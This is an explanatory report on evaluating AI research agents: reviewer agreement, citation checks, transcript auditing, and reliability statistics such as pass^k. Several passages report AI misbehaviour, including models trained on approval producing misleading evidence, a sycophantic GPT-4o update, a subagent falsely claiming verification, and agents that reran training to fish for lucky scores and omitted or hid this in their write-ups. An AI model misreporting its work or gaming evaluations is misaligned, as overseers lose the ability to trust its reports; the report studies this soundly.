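The agent corrected the experts 32 times and misled them 4 times. The experts had 87 claims right before the audit and 115 after it. The agent alone had 104 right, so the experts weren't simply copying it. But the audit fixed none of the 16 claims that both the experts and the agent had wrong. This agent was the weakest of the three, and a stronger one may give more convincing arguments for its wrong answers.

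People without expert knowledge can be much easier to mislead. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. When participants weren't told the correct answers, a chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time. One that always argued for the right answer did no better, at 38%. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the first chatbot persuaded them 21% of the time and the second 67%. Developers can give reviewers similar feedback by mixing in claims with known answers and telling reviewers afterward which ones they got wrong.

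Reviewers' accuracy also depends on how much of an AI fact-checker's output they see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people checked sentences written by Google's Gemini, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people who saw only its search results and quotations were more accurate than unassisted people when its verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and about as accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw its reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the verdict was right (up to 86%), but significantly less accurate than unassisted people when it was wrong.

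This suggests showing an auditor the evidence before the agent's argument, though evidence can mislead too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations built around extracts from the evidence didn't make people rely too much on wrong advice, but warns that cherry-picked extracts could be highly persuasive.

In another version, the fact-checker wrote a case for each side. This neither misled nor helped people, which seems to contradict the results of audit-then-score. The difference may be because an agent in audit-then-score argues only for the verdict it reached, while the two-sided version always includes a case for the wrong answer.

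Assistance also helped less as reviewers gained experience. In a later round, the same pool of reviewers were better at checking without help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Developers therefore have to retest the reviewing process as reviewers gain practice.

People were most useful where the fact-checker was uncertain. Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was 87.7% accurate, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unassisted people. But on the 280 sentences where it was uncertain, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Having people judge only those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also giving them the quotations raised it to 91.3%.

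### Do people prefer answers with better sources?

Choosing between two answers takes less time than checking every claim, so developers can collect thousands of votes. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website for seven weeks in the spring of 2025. A user asked a question, two unnamed models with web search answered it, and the user could vote for one of them. The site collected 12,652 votes on 13 models.

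Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. To find out whether citation quality mattered, the researchers had a language model compare cited pages with the claims they were cited for in about 800 conversations. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for analyzing choices between pairs, to estimate how strongly each feature of an answer is associated with users preferring it.

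The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In either case, an advantage of one unit on the study's scale corresponds to a 57% chance of beating an otherwise evenly matched answer. So a link to Northport's page on solar panels would be associated with about the same increase in an answer's chance of winning as a link to its page on heat-pump grants. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

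The study doesn't prove that irrelevant links caused people to vote for an answer, because answers with many links may have had other attractive qualities. The answers were also short (those to requests for analysis averaged 393 words), and people may treat sources differently when they read a long report for work.

Still, the votes weren't random. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The user also knows why they asked the question, and the experts don't. Votes can therefore show which answer suits the user, but developers need a separate citation check to find out whether the sources support that answer.

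### Ratings come from the few who respond

Most users of a finished product never rate an answer, and those who do are not a random sample. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) explains that people leave ratings when an answer delights them or, far more often, when something has gone wrong. It cites a product whose ratings implied that 34% of its answers were good, when a corrected estimate was 83%.

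Modest differences in response rates can produce a gap of that size. Suppose 8,300 of 10,000 reports are good, and 1% of users with good reports leave a rating, compared with 9.5% of users with bad ones. The developer receives 83 favorable ratings and about 162 unfavorable ones, so only 34% of the ratings are favorable.

The paper builds on post-stratification, a method that estimates quality separately for each group of interactions and then weights each estimate by the group's true size. This helps if users rate some kinds of request more often than others. By itself, the method can't correct for unhappy users being more likely to leave ratings within each group. A developer can reduce that problem by asking a random sample of users for ratings, although some won't respond.

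Ratings can also be too favorable, because users don't complain about errors they haven't noticed. But individual complaints can be useful even when the average rating is misleading. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise answers with and without users' feedback. Revisions made with feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. But when a model had fixed a problem only because of the feedback, LLM judges often preferred the version that hadn't fixed it. A developer who relied on those judges could wrongly conclude that the complaints were useless.

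### Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Developers also use human preferences to train models, which could teach the models to sound right even when they are wrong. In the best-known experiment on this, now dated, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models with rewards designed to imitate human approval (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program.

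People approved more of the models' answers after the models were trained, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the stories and 18.3 points for the programs. Some of the trained models gave cherry-picked or invented evidence for wrong answers.

The set-up may explain much of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that serious bugs made the training unrealistic. In a longer account on LessWrong, they explain that the software cut the stories off after 482 tokens, although the average story had about 5,000. The model usually lacked the information needed to answer correctly, and the reward system's input didn't include the story, so it could reward only how convincing an answer sounded.

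When the critics fixed these faults and used a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the experiment with people. Wen and colleagues replied that withholding the story imitates a busy person who can't read a long source. The size of the effect remains uncertain, but both sides accept that training on approval can reward misleading answers.

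A related problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that, according to the company, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had felt the model was slightly "off", but that favorable results from ordinary users persuaded OpenAI to release it.

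### When reviewers disagree

If two reviewers give the same verdict on 84% of claims, their agreement may be good or barely better than chance. Suppose two officials each check 100 claims and mark 90 as supported and 10 as unsupported. They both accept 82 claims and both reject 2, so they agree on 84. But if each had chosen 90 claims to accept at random, they would have agreed on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

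Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

If each official had instead accepted 50 claims and rejected 50, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of (0.84 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.68.

Some researchers consider kappa too harsh when nearly all the verdicts are the same, so *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* also reports Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently. For the officials who accepted 90 claims each, AC1 is about 0.80 because they agreed on most of the good claims. Their kappa is low because they disagreed about which claims were bad, and both rejected only 2 of the 18 claims that at least one of them rejected. A developer should publish the underlying counts, especially if the review is meant to find errors.

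Even experts often agree only moderately with each other. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts judged how answers to medical questions dealt with particular claims. The average kappa between two experts was 0.48. On a similar measure, agreement about whether an answer stated a claim ranged from 0.75 for sepsis to 0.20 for immunology, although the immunology figure came from only 16 claims.

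Reviewers can disagree with each other by more than the difference a developer wants to measure. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts' ratings of the same output differed by 0.67 points on average, while the two kinds of agent they were comparing differed by 0.39. A developer can't reliably tell from such ratings which agent is better.

High agreement among reviewers doesn't prove that they are right. In the *DeepFact* pilot, reviewers from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first reviewer, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

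When reviewers disagree, a developer can ask for their reasons. In *ReportLogic* (2026), three people compare each pair of reports. If they don't reach a majority, or if the disagreement reflects real ambiguity, an expert reads both reports, the rubric and the reviewers' reasons before deciding. This works well if one reviewer has overlooked a page or misread a criterion.

Averaging reviewers' judgments works less well if the reviewers have different but defensible standards. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) studied experts who assessed the safety of mental-health AI and found that their disagreements reflected different clinical philosophies, which averaging can't resolve. Hwang and colleagues saw something similar when they showed experts verdicts from an LLM judge that differed from the experts' own. Experts grading answers near their field often adopted the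 judge's verdict, while those grading answers about their own research generally considered the difference subjective.

In such cases, the developer should keep the scores separate. If the treasurer gives the heat-pump report 5 out of 5 for its cost comparison and the energy engineer gives it 2 because the report ignores cold winters, the average of 3.5 matches neither opinion. If the housing office sees both scores and the reasons for them, it can decide whether it needs the winter data.

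## How are the steps behind the answer checked?

Developers examine the agent's transcript as well as the finished report. Reviewers who see only the report may notice that a figure is wrong, but they usually can't tell whether the agent searched badly or misread a page, and each fault needs a different fix.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to compare the three heat-pump subsidies, and each step has a 98% chance of being right. If errors are independent and any error ruins the report, the share of runs that succeed is

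0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

An agent that averages one mistake every 50 steps would therefore fail one run in three. The chance that several runs all succeed (pass^k) is lower than the chance that a single run does.

The agent succeeds more often if it can correct its own mistakes. If it corrects half of them, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and about 82% of runs succeed. If it corrects nine in ten, about 96% of runs succeed.

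Errors also tend to cluster, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the error rate per step is 11% on a tenth of the tasks and 1% on the rest. The average is still 2%, but the share of runs without an error rises to

0.9 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.1 × 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.75.

The hard tenth of the tasks then accounts for more than a third of the failures.

One error can also cause others in the same run. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes how agents base later actions on something false they accepted earlier. If the agent misreads Eastvale's loan limit in step 4, it may calculate a cost from the wrong limit in step 9 and reject the scheme in step 15. These later errors don't lower the 67%, because the run had already failed at step 4. But they make recovery harder, since the agent treats the wrong limit as settled.

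### What a reviewer looks for in a transcript

The transcript of the heat-pump task might reveal six kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example | Evidence in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| A search never made | The report ignores what Millbrook's scheme costs to run | No query about those costs |
| A page cited but not opened | The report links to Northport's page for the €5,000 grant | The figure appears only in a search snippet |
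| A result misread | The report describes Eastvale's loan as a grant | The page and the agent's note disagree |
| A finding forgotten | The report leaves out the cost of wiring | The agent read about it early and never used it |
| A contradiction dropped | The report gives one loan limit without comment | Two pages gave different limits |
| A failed step presented as done | The report says the agent checked Millbrook's eligibility rules | An error message where the page should be |

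Software can find some of these faults, for example by comparing the pages the agent cited with the pages it opened. Yu and colleagues use fixed rules to pick out dead links and blocked pages, and a language model to look for errors of judgment. Separating the two keeps developers from blaming the agent's reasoning when a page wouldn't load. A missing search is harder to detect, because the reviewer has to know what the agent should have looked for.

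Reading every run in full takes too long. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs that averaged about 65,000 tokens, or roughly 49,000 words, which takes more than three hours to read. They told their annotators to trace the final answer back through the claims and sources it depended on, then read forward to find the first harmful decision. A reviewer of the heat-pump report could start from the recommendation of Northport, find the figures behind it, and look up where the agent got each one.

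### Where research agents go wrong

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two agent set-ups on 465 tasks with known answers, for a total of 2,790 runs. They divided each transcript into passages that each had one purpose, such as checking a source. Two language models suggested which passages contained errors, then two experts read each run and corrected the suggestions. The seven experts on the project each spent more than 300 hours on this work.

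The experts counted a passage as containing an error only if the agent made or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected how it reached its answer. They didn't count failed searches, tentative guesses or mistakes that the agent corrected.

By this definition, 97.3% of the failed runs contained an error, and so did 36.9% of the successful ones. Since 67.7% of all runs contained an error, these figures imply that just over a quarter of the runs with an error still ended with the right answer. It is therefore too pessimistic to assume that any error leads to a wrong answer. Grading only the final answers would have given these runs full marks despite their faulty steps.

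Errors appeared in 60.5% of the passages where agents made a decision and 51.8% of those where they wrote the final answer, but in only 2.9% of those where they searched. Part of this gap comes from the definition of an error, which doesn't count a bad search until the agent relies on it. Still, a reviewer with little time should start with the decisions and the final answer.

Liang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their failed runs, which came from eight openly available models answering difficult search questions. For each run, an annotator marked the earliest decision that led to the failure and assigned it one cause:

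| Cause of the failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Compared, kept or dropped possible answers badly | 27.2% |
| Never looked for the decisive evidence | 22.8% |
| Accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question | 19.1% |
| Relied on a source without verifying it | 16.5% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, date or other item | 11.3% |
| Gave an answer without support, for no more specific reason | 3.0% |

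In a quarter of the failures, the agent had retrieved text containing the right answer word for word. Agents that searched more were less likely to miss the decisive evidence, but more of their failures came from mishandling possible answers and conditions. Telling an agent to search more can therefore prevent only some failures.

After the decisive error, the agents used their search and reading tools another 16.7 times on average without correcting it. However, the study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover. Both studies used questions with short answers, so the shares may differ for long reports.

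### Can a language model find the error?

Having experts read every transcript would be too expensive, so researchers have tested whether language models can check them instead. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the transcripts of 1,000 runs that contained errors, and it correctly identified the first error in 14.9% of them. They then had the model list the claims the agent relied on, check each for support in the transcript, and trace which later passages used the unsupported ones. This raised the figure to 20.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result with this method, at 24.1%.

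One of their examples shows why the first error is hard to find. An agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about the players, including the year the loser turned professional. It chose the wrong match early on and later used the winner's year to satisfy the clue about the loser. Most of the models flagged the second error, but correcting it wouldn't have helped because the agent was already looking at the wrong match.

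With Liang and colleagues' method, GPT-5.5 found the exact decisive step in 44.9% of their runs. That test was easier in one respect than checking a new report, because the model was given only runs known to have failed. A model that treated every new run as a failure would raise many false alarms. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) has a more realistic mixture, with 538 successes among its 1,423 runs, although most of the runs involve programming and other computer tasks. *Time to REFLECT* also found that judges missed many errors planted in transcripts. Newer models may do better on all these tests.

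Language models can also miss information that an agent has removed. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested models that audit scientific claims against the record of the work. In one case, an agent had used the same data to choose a model and to measure its final performance, which makes the performance look better than it is. The agent had removed a warning about this from its report, and none of the three auditing models detected the omission.

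An accurate diagnosis can help an agent correct a failed run. Liang and colleagues took 213 failed runs by the model Kimi K2.6, resumed each at the step where their method had located the error, and added advice on what to do differently. The agent then answered 17.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.4% when it simply started over. With advice from two other diagnostic methods, it answered only 4.2% and 6.1% correctly. An agent that continues a failed run still has its earlier mistakes in its context, so starting over is better if the diagnosis is wrong.

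### Should the route count toward the grade?

Anthropic advises developers to grade what an agent produces, not the path it took. In its experience, tests that require specific steps in a set order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't foresee. Suppose the six facts needed for the heat-pump task, the amount and eligibility for each city, are on separate pages. An agent could open those pages in 720 different orders, and a test that accepted only one would reject 719 equally valid ones. The agent might also find all six facts in a single national register.

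People who want to grade an agent's steps as well as its answer argue that a right answer can come from luck or a bad source. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the title of an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. A subagent reported that it had found the historian and confirmed the seven talks, but the transcript contained no searches by that subagent. The lead agent repeated the claim and added that it had verified everything else. The title was correct, so a grader with only an answer key would have found no error, but the same behavior could produce a confident wrong answer to another question.

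Checking the steps also shows developers what to repair. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* points out that an agent may plan well and choose the right tools but still fail because an outside service stops responding. A developer who saw only the failure might change instructions that were working. Arize sells software for inspecting transcripts, so it has an interest in this argument, but the point holds whichever software a developer uses.

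Good steps don't guarantee a good result either. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, so a grader who rewarded completed steps would have scored them far too highly.

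The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic also recommends reading transcripts regularly, and in its sample test for a customer-service agent, the agent passes only if it verifies the customer's identity. For research agents, Anthropic suggests checking that the retrieved sources support the claims and that the agent consulted authoritative sources, not just the first ones it found. These checks assess the evidence an agent gathered without requiring it to follow a set order of steps.

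For the heat-pump report, a developer could require the following:

- Every subsidy amount appears in the text of a page that the agent opened.
- The source for each eligibility rule is the city itself or another official body.
- If two pages disagree, the report mentions it or the agent looked for a newer source.
- Every total has a calculation in the transcript with the right inputs.

An agent could meet these requirements with 10 searches or 100, in any order. It would lose points for relying on a snippet, but not for following a bad lead and then dropping it. The requirements can still be too narrow. If the only public record of Millbrook's rules is a newspaper report, an agent would lose points under the second requirement for using the best source available. An agent could also open a page just to satisfy the first requirement and ignore the rest of what it says, so the developer still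 has to grade the report.

### When the write-up and the record disagree

An agent's own account of its work can be misleading even if each sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

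On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the part that followed the task's rules achieved only 15% once training time was taken into account. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, yet both write-ups implied success.

When the models made little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Suppose a method has no effect and its scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then score about 1.5 points above the average. Readers will take that score for an improvement unless they know about the other nine runs.

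The transcripts revealed the reruns and showed that both models knew these would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures, while Sol left them out of its own. The models also presented their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye don't decide whether the models were cheating, confused or inconsistent. These are early results from one task, but they led the researchers to check every claim.

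A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher, probably because it had seen the human paper in training. It didn't mention the paper's method in its write-up, but the transcript shows that it had searched the code for the method's name.

Other researchers have compared write-ups with records on a larger scale. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 scientific articles. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that only 21 of these 135 papers passed an integrity check. The criteria included whether the reported values matched recorded outputs and whether the code did what the paper described. Three agents wrote all 21, and one of them wrote 11. But a paper failed if it missed a single criterion, and a language model did the grading, so the other 114 were not necessarily fabricated.

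People can do the same check by hand. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that wrote 166 papers, has reviewers compare each paper with its code, logs and raw data. They look for results that no file supports and for results that came from a more favorable set-up than the one the paper describes. If the heat-pump report gives a typical saving on heating bills, the housing office's developer can look up how many estimates the agent found and whether it kept only the highest. The software's log of searches and page visits is better evidence for this than the agent's notes, because the model wrote the notes.

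### A nine-point gain that mostly disappeared

Transcripts can also expose faults in the test. Arize reports a case from a talk by Marius Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer. He was testing a new model as a data analyst, and it scored nine points higher than its predecessor. He read the transcripts before sending this result to Anthropic's researchers.

The new model tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which is often a sensible way to keep results manageable. In this test, the limit also happened to avoid a fault in the evaluation software that the older model kept running into. When Buleandra repaired the software, much of the nine-point gain disappeared.

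Repeating the test would not have exposed the problem, because the new model would have avoided the fault each time. The score alone gave no reason for suspicion either, since people expect a newer model to do better. Arize doesn't say how large the remaining gain was or exactly what the fault did, so the case illustrates this kind of error but doesn't show how common it is.

Developers can look for this kind of fault without reading every transcript. Arize suggests finding the tasks whose results changed and comparing the old and new runs where they diverge. If, on a set of 100 tasks, a new model passes 12 that the old one failed and fails 3 that the old one passed, the score rises by nine points and the developer has 15 pairs of transcripts to compare.

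## Does the agent do as well every time?

A transcript records one run, but the agent may do better or worse the next time it gets the same task. Developers therefore give it the task several times and count how often it succeeds.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k where users expect consistent results. If the housing office could easily recognize a good report, it could order five and keep the best, so pass@5 would matter. If it orders the same comparison every month and acts on each one, it needs a high pass^12 to get through a year without a bad report.

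To estimate pass^k, a developer runs the task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, k) / C(*n*, k),

where C(*n*, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from *n*. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because any group of three runs includes a success when only two runs failed.

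The formula is right on average, but it can mislead on a single task when *k* is close to *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates pass^8 at 2.2% from the same 8 successes in 10 runs, but if the true success rate were 80%, eight runs in a row would all succeed about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). With seven successes, the estimate would be zero. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) therefore uses (*c*/*n*)^*k*, which avoids the zeros but is too high on average. More runs reduce both problems.

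An average success rate hides how the failures are distributed. Suppose an erratic agent has a 75% chance of success on every task, while a predictable agent always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and never on the rest:

| | Average success rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| Predictable agent | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The 42% is 0.75³, the lowest possible pass^3 for an agent with a 75% average. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that pass^k exceeds this minimum only when the success rate varies between tasks. Real agents fall between this minimum and their average success rate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, an agent using the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of 500 programming tasks on average. Its pass^5 would have been about 10% if every task had been equally hard for it, but it was 49.1%. Most of its successes therefore came from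 tasks that it solved nearly every time.

The predictable agent is easier to manage once the developer knows its weak tasks. If it always fails on towns that publish their rules in scanned documents, an official can handle those towns and leave the rest to the agent. The official can't tell from a request whether the erratic agent will fail, and so has to check every report. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for measuring reliability separately from accuracy. But until somebody finds the weak tasks, the predictable agent may be more dangerous, because it can give the same wrong answer every time, while running the erratic agent again will often expose its errors.

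### How large does a difference have to be?

A score also depends on which tasks the developer happened to choose. Suppose one agent passes 75 of 100 tasks and another passes 65. The standard error, which measures how much a score *p* on *n* tasks would typically vary by chance, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

or 4.3 percentage points for the better score and 4.8 for the other. If each agent had its own set of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.3² + 4.8²) ≈ 6.4 points. The 95% confidence interval, or error bar, is about two standard errors either way, so the true difference could be anything from −3 to 23 points.

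Now suppose both agents did the same 100 tasks. Both passed 63 and both failed 23, so only the other 14 distinguish them. The agent with 75 passes succeeded on 12 of these and its rival on 2. The standard error of the difference is then

√(12 + 2 − (12 − 2)²/100) / 100 ≈ 3.6 points,

and the interval runs from 3 to 17 points, which excludes zero. The scores haven't changed, but neither agent can now owe its lead to an easier set of tasks.

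Repeating the runs reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs. With ten runs per task, the erratic agent's standard error on 100 tasks falls from 4.3 points to 1.4. The predictable agent's stays at 4.3 because it gets the same results every time, so only new tasks add information. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation to measure the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It would be 0 for the erratic agent and 1 for the predictable one.

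Scores from runs of the same agent can differ by more than the improvements developers announce. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the set-up. With typical variation, a developer needs about 9 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement.

Ranking agents on a single task can take even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had programming agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. When they compared pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the pairings apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

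Still, the best program from three runs was usually better than the program from a single run. But the researchers first had to exclude 10 of the 312 runs for breaking the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores.

Some of the variation in scores comes from the grader. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated an entire test three times for two models, and the scores had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. When its LLM judge graded one fixed set of transcripts three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. Developers can therefore regrade old transcripts to find out how much of a difference the judge alone could produce, without running the agent again.

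### Asking the same research question again

Reports on the same question can vary much more than scores do. For *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026), Pykälä and Kaski sent one open-ended cybersecurity request to Google's research agent ten times in April 2026. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of items that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The median overlap was 0.12 for named things, such as organizations and products, and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. A typical report named 162 things and cited 79 addresses, so two such reports would share about 35 names and one or two addresses.

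The overlap was highest for countries and hacker groups, where the relevant names are few and well known, and close to zero for security products and attack techniques. The tenth report still included new names, so a user who requested only one report would have seen a small part of what the agent could find.

Two different pages can support the same claim, so these figures don't show that any report was wrong. They also come from one product and one request. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found more overlap in AI search products when it compared whole websites instead of individual pages: about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity.

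An agent can also reach different conclusions from run to run, which matters more than a change of sources alone. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents repeatedly analyze identical simulated data on investment returns. Two runs reached different conclusions 12% of the time with the model Opus, 15% with Sol and 20% with Terra. The smaller model Qwen3-32B did much worse. When the data contained a weak real effect, its three runs agreed on only 15% of the samples, less than the 25% expected from three coin flips. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 samples of each kind.

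### Why do identical requests give different results?

An agent's results can vary between runs partly because of how language models write. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random using those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how one different token can lead to a different search.

Developers can turn off this random choice by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, but tiny numerical differences in how servers process requests still cause some variation. A temperature of zero can also make an agent worse. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that one programming agent's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at that setting.

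The live web also makes an agent's answers vary from run to run. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that a search engine returned noticeably different results for the same query at almost the same moment, and that the results differed more after a week. A developer can estimate the effect by repeating the same tasks on a frozen store of pages, such as RetroSearch, and measuring how much less the answers vary.

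The company that hosts a model may also change it between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka kept the agent versions and model names fixed but had no record of which build of each model the hosting companies were using. Testing two agents during the same period, alternating between them, is therefore safer than comparing this month's score with last month's. Developers can also run regression tests, which repeat tasks an agent used to pass, to notice when an update has made it worse.

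### Has reliability improved as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark that involves web browsing, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They average the first three areas into an overall reliability score and report safety separately, because a rare disaster could be missed in an average.

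To measure consistency of outcomes, they ran each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is

(2*p* − 1)².

Five successes or five failures score 1, and four successes out of five score 0.36. Over many runs, the erratic agent would score 0.25 and the predictable one 1, although they are equally accurate. An agent that always fails would also score 1, so developers have to read this measure alongside accuracy.

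Reliability rose much less than accuracy over the 24 months. It improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

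The comparison depends partly on the choice of scale, because even the least accurate agent scored 0.69 for reliability, which left less room to improve. In *New Paper*, an article about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the measures are partly subjective. They add that agents would be fully reliable within three years if the trend continued in a straight line, but they don't expect it to.

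The researchers also had to correct their consistency formula, which had scored every task with mixed results as zero. The correction raised the range of outcome consistency from 30%–75% to 55%–87%, but the gap between accuracy and reliability remained. Stronger models have come out since, and neither benchmark requires agents to write long reports.

To test robustness, the researchers made some of the agents' tools fail, and most agents recovered well. The agents had more trouble with reworded requests, keeping between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy, averaged over the two benchmarks. One rewording turned a carefully written question about the population of Paris into a hurried message with abbreviations. The formula for these figures counts any improvement as no change, so chance alone would push them slightly below 100%.

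Some models' scores fell much more on GAIA than on the customer-service tasks, probably because a slightly different reading of an open question can lead an agent to search for something completely different. A developer testing the housing office's agent should write each request in several ways, including the way a busy official would type it.

### Does an agent's confidence predict its errors?

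After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They checked calibration, as BrowseComp's graders do, and discrimination, or whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that says "75%" after every task and succeeds on 75% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help an official decide which reports to check.

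The measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Uninformative ratings score 0.5. The agents in the tracker score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent is one of the two that score only 0.54. Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA hasn't, and it has worsened in some of the newest ones. An agent with poor discrimination can't choose well when to answer "I don't know".

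Disagreement between runs can also warn of errors. Suppose the erratic agent answers a yes-or-no question twice. Its answers agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, and when they agree, they are right 0.5625/0.625 = 90% of the time. An official could accept those answers and look up the others. The predictable agent's two answers always agree but are right only 75% of the time, so this check finds none of its errors.

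### Does a revised report keep what was already right?

A user who finds a gap in a report will often ask the agent to fix it, which gives the agent another chance to make mistakes. Chen, Li and colleagues tested this with MR DRE, an evaluation they published in January 2026. Five research agents wrote reports on 266 questions with rubrics. A language model then played the user and asked for one missing point, asked for a change of format, or simply told the agent to reflect on the report and revise it.

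The agents made the requested change more than 90% of the time in nearly every case. But they also damaged parts of the report that the request didn't concern. The table shows the share of previously covered criteria whose scores fell after each kind of request:

| Agent | Add a missing point | Change the format | Reflect and revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
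| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
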